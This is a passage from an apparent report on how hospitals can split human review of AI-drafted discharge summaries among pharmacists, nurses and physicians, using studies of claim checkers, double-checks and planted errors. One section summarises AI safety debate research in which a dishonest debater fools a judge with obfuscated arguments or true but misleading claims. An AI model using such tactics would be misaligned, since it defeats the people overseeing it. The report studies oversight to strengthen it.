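The editing figures given earlier come from *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, a study at NYU Langone Health in New York. Ten residents edited two hospital courses for each of 100 general medicine patients, one written by GPT-4 and one by the patient's own clinicians, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each text. They changed less of the AI drafts than of the clinicians' drafts.

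Eight attending physicians then compared the two edited versions for each patient, making 200 comparisons. They rated the edited AI drafts as more complete. They judged the clinician-drafted version freer of false or unsupported statements in 52 comparisons and the AI-drafted version freer in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the 52 preferences were slight, and the physicians attributed many of the AI drafts' errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order.

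The residents may have trusted the AI drafts too much. William Small, who led the study, warned in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* that a model can convince clinicians that its text is correct. But the AI drafts may also have had more errors to begin with. To fit within the model's limits, the software summarised the notes, then summarised those summaries, and often lost the order of events. Nobody counted the errors in the drafts before the residents edited them, so the study can't show how many they caught.

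The time limit probably mattered too. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, point out that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may not have been enough for reviewers to notice subtle errors. A documentation specialist or an off-ward pharmacist would often be in the same position.

The residents left more unsupported statements in AI drafts than in other clinicians' drafts, even though they had suitable training and part of their task was to remove such statements. They were working in their own field, and no arm of the study used an AI checker, so the study didn't test whether AI helps clinicians check content outside their expertise.

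### Links to the source

After the study, NYU Langone and Epic added a link from each fact in the AI draft to the note it came from. A reviewer can use these links to check whether the note supports the statement without searching the whole record.

Software can link each statement in a summary to its source as it writes. Stanford's MedAgentBrief, for example, tags each statement it adds to the draft with the note it came from, then turns the tags into citations at the end (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026, *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*).

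A link takes the reviewer to one note, which may not be the right one. Suppose Mrs Hale's draft listed her furosemide as 40 mg once a day and linked to the admission note. That note does give 40 mg, the dose she took at home, but her discharge order doubled it. A reviewer who opened only the link would approve the wrong dose. A pharmacist would probably check the discharge order anyway, but a less-expert reviewer might treat the link as proof.

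Reviewers also have to open the links. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) gave eight physicians AI summaries of patients' heart failure histories that ended with references to the source notes. The physicians answered 19 questions about the history of each of eight patients, using the record alone for some patients and both the record and the summary for others.

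With the summary, participants answered 86.7% of the questions correctly and took an average of 9.5 minutes. Without it, they answered 88.1% correctly and took 10.3 minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants with a summary relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, so they probably didn't follow most of the references, though they said they valued having them. Some wanted to point at a statement to see its source instead of scrolling to the end.

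The physicians went back to the record more often for questions about medications. They relied on the summary alone for 82.7% of questions about heart valve disease, but for only 51.7% of those about doses of diuretics such as furosemide and 27.6% of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a group of blood-pressure drugs that includes ramipril. They may have checked the record because medication mistakes are dangerous, or because the summaries were less helpful on those points.

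Of these studies, this one comes closest to having non-specialists use AI help with specialist content, because seven of the eight physicians weren't cardiologists. But most of them worked in internal medicine, where heart failure is common. They were also asked to look up answers, not to find errors in the summaries. Verma and colleagues had no score for the summaries alone and no comparison group of cardiologists, so the study lacked two of the four arms.

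### Automated claim checkers

Software can also do the comparison itself and show the reviewer only the statements that seem wrong. VeriFact, the system by Chung and colleagues mentioned earlier, works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the draft into claims that are each either true or false.
2. The software splits the patient's notes in the same way and stores the resulting facts, each with its date, the type of note and the author's profession.
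3. For each claim, it searches for the stored facts that are closest in meaning or wording, and keeps up to 50 of them.
4. The language model compares the claim with those facts and labels it. "Supported" means that the record backs it, "Not Supported" that the record contradicts it or backs only part of it, and "Not Addressed" that the record doesn't mention it. The model also gives a reason for the label.

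In one example, a draft stated that a man with a severe bile duct infection needed a breathing tube because his septic shock was getting worse. VeriFact found nursing notes showing that he had the tube for a procedure, and labelled the claim "Not Supported". A documentation specialist could confirm the mismatch by comparing the claim with those notes, without knowing much about septic shock, but only because a nurse had written down the reason for the tube.

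Chung and colleagues tested the system on hospital courses for 100 patients, some written by a model and some by clinicians. They split the courses into 13,290 statements, and three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each one. The majority vote, with further review of disputed statements, became the reference standard. The work took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement.

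These are the results for the text written by the model:

| | Short claims | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between clinicians | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| Agreement between VeriFact and the reference standard | 88.8% | 92.7% |
| Agreement between clinicians when at least one chose "Not Supported" | 34.0% | 31.4% |

The first two rows aren't a fair comparison between clinicians and VeriFact, although Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better at this than the average clinician. Two clinicians can disagree because either one made a mistake, while VeriFact's score counts only its own mistakes against a majority vote. If there were only two labels, and each clinician was right 94% of the time and made mistakes independently, two clinicians would agree on about 89% of statements. The clinicians' 88.5% agreement on short claims is therefore consistent with each being right about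 94% of the time, which is better than VeriFact. By the same reasoning, clinicians and VeriFact were about equally good on whole sentences.

Overall agreement can mislead when most statements are correct, just as accuracy can in checking filled prescriptions. The last row of the table is more worrying because it covers the statements where a reviewer would be looking for errors, and the clinicians agreed on those barely more than chance would predict. A hospital could therefore find that its specialists disagree about many of the statements a checker flags, which would leave a less-expert reviewer with no settled judgement to follow.

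VeriFact did worse on text written by clinicians. Even with both negative labels combined, it agreed with the reference standard on about 79% of statements. The clinicians knew things that weren't in the notes, such as what the patient said at the bedside. Chung and colleagues warn that the same could happen when people add information to an AI draft. The checker would then label a nurse's uncharted observation, such as Mrs Hale's confusion after dark, as "Not Addressed".

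The opposite problem occurs when the record already contains an error. VeriFact treats the notes as true, so if several notes repeated a diagnosis that came from a misread heart tracing, it would mark that diagnosis as supported.

Splitting text into claims can also go wrong. In one case, the model took a sentence that listed several tests and their results and extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes. A physician would see at once that a heart scan can't show that, but a reviewer without medical training might spend several minutes looking for it.

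Other checkers produce far more false alarms. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review, describes a system that extracts statements from a report, looks for errors and then verifies its findings. The extra steps raised the share of flags that were real errors from 6.3% to 15.9%, so a reviewer would still have to dismiss about five false flags for every real error. A specialist could do that quickly, but a less-expert reviewer would have to look into each flag or pass them all to the specialist, who would then save little time.

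Asking several models to vote can help. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* tested this on summaries of cancer research. Agreement with human experts was highest (kappa 0.67) when at least four of five models had to accept a statement.

AI's clearest advantage is speed. *Artificial Authority* describes a model that rated summaries of patient records in 22 seconds each, compared with about ten minutes for physicians, and its ratings agreed well with theirs. But the model scored general qualities such as accuracy and thoroughness, while a reviewer who has to correct a summary needs to know which statement is wrong.

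Chung and colleagues tested clinicians and VeriFact separately. Nobody in the study checked a draft with VeriFact's help, so it is unknown whether its labels would help nurses or technicians find more errors, or whether these reviewers would accept the labels without question.

### Why claim checkers miss omissions

Chung and colleagues acknowledge that an automated checker can't find omissions, a limitation it shares with a person who reviews a draft claim by claim. The nurse's teaching note about Mrs Hale's morning weighing may be in the database, but no claim in the draft prompts the checker to look for it.

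Omissions can even raise the score. In the draft about the man with the bile duct infection, VeriFact marked 27 of 30 claims as supported, or 90%. Deleting the other three would raise the score to 100%. Deleting another 20 true claims would leave it at 100%, even though the summary would have lost most of its content.

The software could run the check in reverse, taking each fact in the record and seeing whether the draft contains it. This would find missing facts, but far too many, because eight days of notes might hold thousands of facts and somebody has to decide which few belong in the summary.

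In MedFactEval, the other system that Grolleau and colleagues describe, clinicians make that decision. For each of 30 patients, senior physicians chose three facts that a good summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment. Ten language models then voted on whether an AI summary contained each fact. Seven physicians did the same, and their majority vote was the reference standard.

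For summaries by a GPT-4o version of MedAgentBrief, the models' vote agreed with the physicians' majority at a kappa of 0.81. A single physician's agreement with the majority of the other six averaged 0.67. For a version based on DeepSeek-R1, the models were only about two points better than a single physician. These figures are uncertain because they are based on just 90 facts, but the models did at least as well as one physician at this narrow task.

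The method also measured omissions. When GPT-4o wrote the summary in a single pass, it included 48% of the facts that physicians considered most important. MedAgentBrief's several passes raised that to 65%, which still left out about a third. Newer models would probably miss fewer.

MedFactEval can detect an omission only if someone has already listed the missing fact. The physicians in the study chose their facts from the discharge summary by the patient's own physician, so they wouldn't normally have chosen anything that summary left out. A hospital using AI drafts would have no such summary. Its clinicians would have to list the important facts themselves, preferably before reading the draft.

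Clinicians could each list the facts from their own field that a summary should include, a promising way to divide the work that none of these studies tested. For a patient with heart failure, the nurse could list the advice about weighing, the pharmacist the instruction to stop ibuprofen, and the physician the cause of the heart failure. Software or a documentation specialist could then check the draft for those facts, which requires much less knowledge than deciding what should be there.

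## Which errors does a divided review miss?

A divided review can let a dangerous summary through even if every reviewer does their own part perfectly. Two true statements can together describe an unsafe plan, and an important fact can fall outside every reviewer's part. Reviewers may also put in less effort when they know a colleague is checking too, and they may all overlook the same errors if they use the same AI tool. Researchers have studied the loss of effort in some depth, mostly among nurses who double-check drugs. The evidence on the other three problems is indirect.

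### Correct parts that are unsafe together

Suppose Mrs Hale's draft had an eleventh statement, that she continues to take diltiazem, a drug that slows the heart. An emergency department doctor started it on her first night because atrial fibrillation was making her heart race. A scan on the third day showed that her heart was pumping weakly. Guidelines advise against diltiazem in such patients because it can weaken the heart further, but nobody stopped the drug.

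The pharmacist compares the diltiazem in Mrs Hale's summary with the discharge order and finds that the drug and dose match. The physician confirms that she has heart failure and atrial fibrillation. Both are right, but she goes home on a drug that could worsen her heart failure and put her back in hospital. Comparing the summary with the orders would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in her treatment and the summary records it accurately, yet the review is one of the last chances for anyone to notice it.

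Many pharmacists would ask about her heart before approving diltiazem. But if the hospital divides the draft strictly by section, the pharmacist receives only the medications and the matching part of the record, which may not include the heart scan. Eleven statements make 55 pairs. If the pharmacist checks the diltiazem and the other statements are assigned as before, a single reviewer sees both statements in only ten of those pairs. Most of the other 45 are harmless to split, such as the appointment date and the heel dressing, but one of them is the diltiazem and the heart failure.

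No study seems to have counted how often divided reviews miss errors of this kind. The closest evidence comes from *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff had to give an opioid safely despite planted hazards. One hazard was a documented allergy, which resembles the diltiazem problem because an order and an allergy entry can both be accurate but dangerous together. Only 55% of participants identified it. Physicians were more likely to notice it than nurses and healthcare assistants, who were more careful about expiry dates and the choice of syringe. A reviewer who has access to both facts may therefore still fail to connect them.

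AI safety researchers ran into a related problem with the debates described earlier. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested the method with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters split their answers into smaller claims, argued about one of them, and repeated this until they reached a claim simple enough to judge.

A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. Such an "obfuscated argument" has many steps, only a few of them wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong, and can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. The judge would hear much the same exchange if the argument were sound.

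Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody has found. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one claim must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could also find the factors. Barnes and Christiano had no solution to this problem, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later theoretical post, describes natural ways of dividing up a question that still have it.

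Similarly, in a divided review of Mrs Hale's draft, each statement a reviewer picks is correct, but the plan as a whole is wrong, so checking a random sample of statements wouldn't help. An experienced physician might also feel uneasy about the plan before they can explain why.

But an obfuscated argument contains a false step, which someone with enough time could find by checking every step. Every statement about Mrs Hale is true, so even a perfect check of each of the eleven would find nothing. Her problem is also much easier to recognise once a clinician sees "weak heart" beside "diltiazem", and confirming the danger takes a minute. The debaters' arguments can be too long to check in full, whereas a discharge summary takes a few minutes to read and is not written to mislead.

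Another problem that Barnes and Christiano describe, "misleading implications", is a closer match. A dishonest debater makes only true claims, which together give a false impression. The honest debater can't object, because the rules require choosing one claim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano solved this by also asking in each round which answer is better, given everything in that round. A hospital can similarly ask one person whether the whole plan is safe for the patient.

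This person would be a final reader, who gets the complete draft after the other reviewers have corrected it. A physician is the natural choice. The final reader would check whether the drugs suit the diagnoses, whether each problem has a plan, and whether the account of the stay agrees with the lists. Reading for conflicts is much quicker than searching eight days of notes, but every draft would still take some of a physician's time. A physician who sees three approvals at the top of the page may also skim.

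A cheaper step is to give the pharmacist the diagnoses, the heart scan and the kidney results along with the medication list. With that information, the pharmacist would probably have caught the diltiazem, but would still miss a conflict such as a dressing that needs changing every three days when the patient has nobody to change it. A hospital that can afford a final reader should therefore have one as well.

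### Omissions without an owner

Suppose a scan also showed a swollen gland under Mrs Hale's arm, and a surgeon took a biopsy, a small sample of tissue, on her sixth day. The laboratory needs ten days, so she goes home before the result arrives. The draft doesn't mention the biopsy. The pharmacist has no drug to check. The nurse sees a small wound that is healing well, and the documentation specialist checks only the statements in the draft. The physician confirms the account of her heart failure. All four have done what the hospital asked, but none has noticed the omission, so a cancer result could go to a surgeon who assumes the ward team is following it up.

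An unresolved doubt about a diagnosis is even easier to lose. For example, a cardiologist might write that the heart failure may have come first and caused the atrial fibrillation, and ask for another scan once the patient's heart rate has settled. The draft might state only that the atrial fibrillation caused the heart failure. No system lists such doubts the way a laboratory system can list every test without a result. They may appear in one sentence of one note, or exist only in the cardiologist's memory.

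Under the rule suggested earlier, the discharging physician checks any statement without an owner. That would cover Mrs Hale's thyroid test, which the draft mentions, but not the biopsy, which it omits. Whoever is responsible for pending results therefore has to look for them in the laboratory system before reading the draft.

Studies of drug checks show that the check people carry out can fall far short of the written procedure. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers recorded 29 errors in ordering or preparing a drug that a double-check could still have stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error but didn't recognise the mistake. In the other 15, the check apparently never covered that step. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check.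 Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% checked any of the others. A simulated emergency is more rushed than a discharge, but a hospital shouldn't assume that "reviewed by nursing" means a nurse considered everything.

The best remedy is to name one owner for each item that several professions share, and to specify where that person should look. For Mrs Hale's ward, the list might begin like this:

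| Shared item | Owner | Where the owner looks |
|---|---|---|
| Results that haven't come back | Documentation specialist | Laboratory system's list of unfinished tests |
| Unexpected findings on scans | Discharging physician | Every scan report from the stay |
| Doubts about the diagnosis | Discharging physician | Specialists' notes, and the specialists themselves |
| Advice to the patient and family | Discharging nurse | Teaching notes |
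| Blood tests that a new drug requires | Pharmacist | Discharge orders and drug guidance |

The documentation specialist can find the biopsy without understanding it, but a physician has to decide who will read the result. The summary should give that person's name and the date the result is due. If no results are pending, the owner should write that, because a blank could also mean that nobody looked.

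Assigning each item to a named person has weaknesses too. If only one person is responsible, nobody else may notice when that person forgets an item. A long list also encourages people to write "none" automatically, and it covers only what the hospital thought of in advance. The row for diagnostic doubts is the least reliable because it depends on a busy specialist answering a question.

### Less effort when someone else is checking

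A hospital could also have two people check the same content, so that one catches what the other misses. Nurses have done this for decades when giving drugs, with disappointing results.

In an independent double-check, each nurse compares the drug and dose with the order without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by holding out a syringe and asking, "This is 5 mg of morphine, isn't it?" The second nurse is then more likely to see 5 mg, even if the syringe contains something else.

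Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that two checks work better than one. They rated only three studies as good quality. One found that double-checking was associated with fewer errors, another found no significant association, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured patient harm, and only three reported whether the checks were independent or primed.

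The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, responded in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. Its objection is reasonable, because a review that could rarely distinguish independent checks from non-independent ones can't show that independent checks fail.

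In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records.

Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses gave 92.5% of these a primed check and only 36 doses, or 1%, an independent one. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. Double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100, most of them minor, and the others had 71 per 100. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average.

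Double-checking looked better where it was optional. Nurses chose to do it for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. They may have asked for help when a dose worried them, which is a sensible reason to double-check. But they were less likely to double-check when multitasking, so calmer conditions could explain part of the difference even after adjustment.

Removing the requirement for independent double-checks doesn't seem to have caused harm in one paediatric intensive care unit. Konwinski, Steenland, Miller and their colleagues (2024) found that rates of error and harm didn't differ between the periods before and after the change. The change didn't apply to chemotherapy and intravenous feeding, which followed a separate process. The study compared two periods in one unit, so other changes there could have hidden an effect.

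Almost nobody had tested truly independent checks until a randomised simulation published in March 2026. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026), Westbrook describes the trial, which her group ran with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses prepared drugs with planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes in pairs whose members checked separately.

| Share of planted errors found | One nurse | Independent pair | What two fully independent checks would find |
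|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63% | 83% | 86% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 67% | 93% |

The last column is calculated from the first by assuming that both nurses work as carefully as they do alone and that their misses are unrelated. Overall, pairs achieved about half of the predicted improvement. Experienced nurses achieved most of it. Early-career nurses achieved none, though their drop from 73% to 67% could easily be chance. Pairs also took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

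Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when checking in pairs than when checking alone. The two nurses in a pair together found more errors than single nurses did, so the 10% figure appears to describe each nurse's performance as the first of two checkers. She attributes this individual decline to social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task.

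Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. This proposal is closer to ISMP's "judicious" use of double-checks than the titles of the two articles suggest. British hospitals may soon add evidence. A feasibility study listed in the ISRCTN database of clinical studies is preparing for a trial of fewer routine double-checks.

Social loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second checker. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people monitored an automated system for failures, alone or with a partner. Partners who expected only a team score did fewer cross-checks and each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and pairs outperformed individuals.

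A loss of that size would make some overlapping reviews worse than a single one. In the hypothetical calculation of missed errors, a pharmacist who found 90% of medication errors left 0.12 per draft, and a physician who rechecked the list and found 60% of the remaining errors cut this to 0.05. If sharing the work made each of them find a quarter fewer, their rates would fall to 67.5% and 45%, and together they would leave 0.21 errors per draft, more than the 0.12 left by the pharmacist working alone.

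A pure role split may protect against this, since a pharmacist who knows that nobody else will check the doses has good reason to be careful. The physician who signs last is more exposed. One of the doctors interviewed in Queensland found it reassuring that two people had already checked the medications, and a reassured final reader might skim. It would help to give the final reader the separate task of looking for conflicts between sections, so that the earlier approvals don't seem to have settled the question.

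A blind second check is the better remedy where a mistake could be very dangerous, as with the dose of apixaban. The physician would see Mrs Hale's age, latest weight and creatinine and enter a dose before the software showed the pharmacist's. If the doses differed, the physician and pharmacist would discuss why. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service says the two checks must be independent to be effective, but adds that changing the process to make an error less likely may work better than adding a check.

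Software would have to hide the first answer from the second reviewer, because a policy alone didn't achieve this in Sydney. Signatures don't prove that a second check was independent, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* that studies often count a documented check as adherence without measuring its independence. Blind checks take five or six minutes each, so they are practical for a few drugs but not for every statement in every draft.

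### The same tool for every reviewer

Working alongside a machine can also make a reviewer less careful. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* describes an experiment in which people found fewer defects when they believed they were in a team with a robot and could see its work. An AI checker that highlights doubtful statements could make every reviewer less careful about the same statements.

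Suppose Mrs Hale's oxygen level fell on two nights, and her nurse recorded it only in the flowsheet. According to the draft summary, she breathed comfortably throughout her stay. An AI checker that searches only the notes doesn't highlight this sentence. A second nurse and the physician then review the draft, but both spend their time on the highlighted statements.

The loss can be large even when each reviewer performs well. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same 9% of errors (30% × 30%).

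Now suppose both reviewers use a tool that highlights 80% of errors. Each finds 85% of the highlighted errors and 10% of the others, and their misses are independent apart from the tool's influence. The table shows what happens to 100 errors.

| | Highlighted | Not highlighted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Errors that one reviewer misses | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Errors that both reviewers miss | 1.8 | 16.2 | 18 |

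Each reviewer still misses 30% of the errors, but together they now miss 18%, twice as many as before. The tool didn't highlight nine in ten of those. Adding a third reviewer with the same tool would only reduce the share missed to about 15%, whereas three independent reviewers would miss less than 3%.

The same calculation works for any tool. If h is the share of errors that it highlights, and a reviewer finds a share a of those and a share b of the rest, then:

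Share that both miss = h(1 − a)² + (1 − h)(1 − b)²

This exceeds the independent figure by h(1 − h)(a − b)². In the example, the excess is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.75², or 9 percentage points. It grows with the gap between a and b, so a tool reduces the value of a second opinion most when reviewers pay little attention to anything it leaves unmarked.

A hospital might not notice the missed errors even if it estimated the total from the overlap between two reviewers' findings. To do this, it would multiply the numbers of errors each reviewer found and divide by the number both found. With independent reviewers, this gives 70 × 70 ÷ 49, or 100, which is correct. With the shared tool, both reviewers find 58 of the same errors, and the estimate falls to about 84. Since they found 82 between them, the hospital would conclude that it had missed two or three errors, when it had missed 18.

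Nobody appears to have measured this effect in clinicians who check summaries, but earlier experiments give some reason to expect it. People who saw the full output of Google DeepMind's fact-checker became less accurate when the fact-checker was wrong. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, people who saw GPT-4's answers had more similar scores than the small group that didn't, but they may still have made different mistakes from one another.

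Giving the reviewers different tools would help if the tools miss different errors. Two products from different companies may run on the same language model or receive the same selection of notes, in which case both would miss Mrs Hale's oxygen levels. A second tool that reads the flowsheets would be more useful than a more capable one that doesn't. The hospital would also have to pay for both tools and train people to use them.

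A pair may miss fewer errors if one reviewer works without a tool. If that reviewer found only 50% of errors but missed them independently, the pair would miss 30% × 50%, or 15%, which is less than two stronger reviewers with the same tool would miss. This advantage could disappear, because errors that are hard for software may also be hard for people. If the unaided reviewer found 55% of the errors that the tool highlights and 30% of the rest, that reviewer would still find 50% overall, but the pair would again miss 18%.

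Reviewers could also keep the shared tool and spend more time on what it doesn't highlight. If each reviewer found 40% of the unhighlighted errors instead of 10%, the share of errors that both missed would fall from 18% to 9%. This adds no software cost, but it uses some of the time that the highlights were supposed to save.

### Finding the gaps with planted errors

A hospital can find out which of these problems it has by planting errors in drafts and recording who finds each one, as *Opioid Room of Horrors* did with its hazards. It could add diltiazem to the medication list of a patient with a weak heart, or delete a pending biopsy. It should also plant errors that the AI tool doesn't highlight. Because the hospital knows every planted error, it can count how many all the reviewers missed, which it can't do from the overlap between two reviewers' findings.

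Planted errors can also give each reviewer the individual feedback that restored the pairs' advantage in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. They should be mixed with ordinary work, because people who know they are being tested may try harder than usual. A planted error must never reach a patient's real summary, so the safest method is to use drafts from past stays and tell reviewers in advance that some of the drafts they check will be old ones with planted errors.

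The test needs enough planted errors of each type. If a review catches all 30 planted drug–diagnosis conflicts, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Planted errors also cover only the kinds of mistake the hospital has thought of. To find other kinds, a physician could compare a few finished summaries with the full records each month, and ask the patients' family doctors what they needed to know but couldn't find.

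## Do reviewers have the time, access and authority to correct a summary?

Planted errors can show whether reviewers notice a mistake, but a reviewer who notices one may still be unable to correct it. The pharmacist who spots Mrs Hale's diltiazem may have ten minutes before the next discharge, no way to reach the cardiologist who read the scan, and no authority to stop the drug. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "oversight asymmetry" for situations in which a hospital expects someone to verify and correct AI-written text, but that person lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it well.

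### What a reviewer needs

Atiku and colleagues look at five elements together:

1. **Responsibility:** what the hospital expects the reviewer to verify.
2. **Demand:** how much work a proper check takes.
3. **Access:** whether the reviewer can get the records and first-hand knowledge that the check depends on.
4. **Time:** how long the reviewer can really spend on it.
5. **Authority:** whether anything changes when the reviewer finds a problem.

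Responsibility and demand define the reviewer's job, and access, time and authority are the resources for doing it. An asymmetry exists if one of these resources falls well short of what the job demands and the shortfall keeps the reviewer from finding a problem, fixing it or passing it on. For example, a pharmacist with a free hour and full authority still can't explain why Mrs Hale's ramipril was stopped if nobody wrote down the reason.

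The elements don't add up to a score, and a complaint about workload or a mistake by the AI doesn't prove an asymmetry. A reviewer can have a heavy responsibility without an asymmetry, as long as the check is manageable and they have what they need to do it. So the same check may be reasonable on one ward but not on another.

The table applies the elements to Mrs Hale's draft. The entries are guesses about a typical hospital, and a real hospital could differ a lot.

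| | Pharmacist | Bedside nurse | Documentation specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Drugs, doses and changes | Mobility, wounds, teaching and unfinished tasks | Dates, appointments and pending results |
| Demand | Compare three drug lists and find a reason for each change | Compare the draft with the charts and with what she saw | Search several systems for items that the draft may omit |
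| Access | Has the orders, but may lack the reason a drug stopped | Saw Mrs Hale today, but may know little about her first week | Has the record, but may not know which findings matter |
| Time | Competes with other patients' discharges | Competes with the care of everyone on the shift | Easier to set aside in advance |
| Authority | Can often correct the list, but must ask before changing treatment | Can add observations, but can't usually delay a discharge alone | Can correct a date, but must pass on most other problems |

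Each reviewer has a different problem, so a hospital can't solve all three in the same way. An extra ten minutes would help the nurse, but it wouldn't help a documentation specialist decide whether a nodule on a scan belongs in the summary. The specialist needs someone to ask, and the pharmacist needs physicians to record why they stop a drug.

Atiku and colleagues also distinguish authority to correct one document from authority to change the system that produced it. Suppose the software keeps taking furosemide doses from the admission note. The pharmacist can correct Mrs Hale's draft today and another patient's tomorrow, but may have no way to get anyone to change the software. The hospital would keep seeing successful corrections, while the pharmacist would spend time every day on a problem that somebody else could fix once.

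### Evidence from Reddit

The evidence behind the concept is thin. Atiku and colleagues analysed 64 public Reddit threads from 2021 to April 2026, with 2,848 comments from 1,723 accounts. They didn't observe any hospital that used AI to write summaries. They had planned to study AI-written discharge documents for newborn babies, but widened the question after their search found almost no threads that discussed them. Only seven threads were mainly about AI documentation or communication, and the researchers' account of the checking work is based on four of those.

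Nobody could confirm that the commenters were the nurses and physicians they claimed to be, and people with a grievance have more reason to post. To reduce the risk of reading their own theory into the threads, the researchers kept the concept out of their search terms and first round of coding, and looked for cases that didn't fit. As they acknowledge, the threads can suggest how a mismatch might arise but can't show how often it does.

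The most relevant thread came from a clinician in inpatient rehabilitation who had received an AI-written discharge summary from another hospital. The summary was well written and listed the drugs the patient had started, but it didn't explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anticonvulsant, a drug that prevents seizures. The clinician couldn't tell whether the patient had ever had a seizure, or whether anyone planned to reduce the dose. Everything in the summary was already in the medication record.

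This clinician had become the summary's reviewer without anyone planning it. The patient had already arrived, and the missing reasons were in another hospital's notes or another physician's memory. A physician at the first hospital could have added them in a sentence. But the complaint rests mainly on one person's account, and physicians' summaries often lack reasons too, as Austin Health's did.

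Others in the same thread were more positive. One clinician had used language models to draft discharge summaries and found that they made mistakes and left out details, which the clinician had to put back, but that they still saved time overall. In a thread about an electronic record's summary feature, another clinician always read the draft, checked the consultation details and added what was missing, and estimated that the tool had at least halved the work. Several people in that thread liked that each statement linked to its source note.

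One physician in a separate thread had given up on AI scribes, which turn conversations with patients into notes. Every note still needed editing, and the physician had relied on writing notes to organise and check their own thinking. If that experience is common, physicians who edit a draft instead of writing the note lose a check that was never a separate step.

### When someone answers

Several threads describe divided responsibility that worked because a reviewer with a doubt could raise it with someone else. One paediatric nurse practitioner was sometimes the only clinician to see a patient on a given day, but an attending physician had to review every case immediately before discharge. The nurse practitioner couldn't make the final decision but could always reach the person who did. In another thread, a parent described nurses who persuaded a physician to leave a baby's feeding tube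 in for one more day.

The opposite happened in a thread about a newborn. Both nurses and physicians thought it unsafe to send the baby home, but another department approved the discharge. Every nurse refused to sign, and the nurse manager completed the paperwork. The nurses knew enough to recognize the danger, but their refusal did not stop the discharge. One reply questioned whether the other department had the authority to approve it.

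None of these cases involved an AI-written summary, but they suggest that a reviewer doesn't need the authority to make the final decision, as long as someone who can act on a doubt hears about it before the patient leaves. For Mrs Hale, the ward could require the discharging physician to respond to a marked statement before the software releases the summary. If the physician can't be reached, the summary might state that ramipril stopped on her third day and that the reason is unconfirmed, and say who will ring her family doctor about it, so that the next clinician can see what is unresolved.

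Reviewers need a way to report repeated problems, separate from correcting each summary. Atiku and colleagues recommend that each report go to a named person with a duty to respond, and that repeated reports lead to changes in the software, the workflow or the staffing. They cite proposals modelled on how clinicians report drug side effects, where reports that seem minor individually can reveal a pattern. A nurse who corrected a wrong wound site could report it in a few seconds, and the person who maintained the software could check whether the same error was occurring on other wards.

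### What nurses reported in 2026

Recent surveys and interviews suggest that many nurses lack time or feel unable to overrule AI tools. However, most of the questions were about AI in general, and most of the organisations involved have a stake in the results.

Black Book Research, a market research company, polled 202 nurses in August 2026. According to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*, 55% spent more time validating or correcting AI output, and 63% had gained new tasks without losing old ones. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, and 56% said managers treated its output as objective even when it lacked context. A third were less willing to report a near miss, which is worrying for hospitals that rely on staff reports to find software faults.

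Even a random sample of 202 could put the 55% about seven points too high or too low, and TechTarget doesn't explain how Black Book found its nurses. The tools included risk alerts and staffing software as well as documentation, so the 38% may have little to do with correcting a summary. A nurse who would hesitate to dismiss a sepsis alert might readily correct a wrong wound site. Black Book also has a commercial interest in the industry it surveys. Black Book Research's *Black Book Report Warns Hospital AI Adoption Is Outpacing Cybersecurity Controls* (2026) describes another of its reports, which comes with a directory of vendors.

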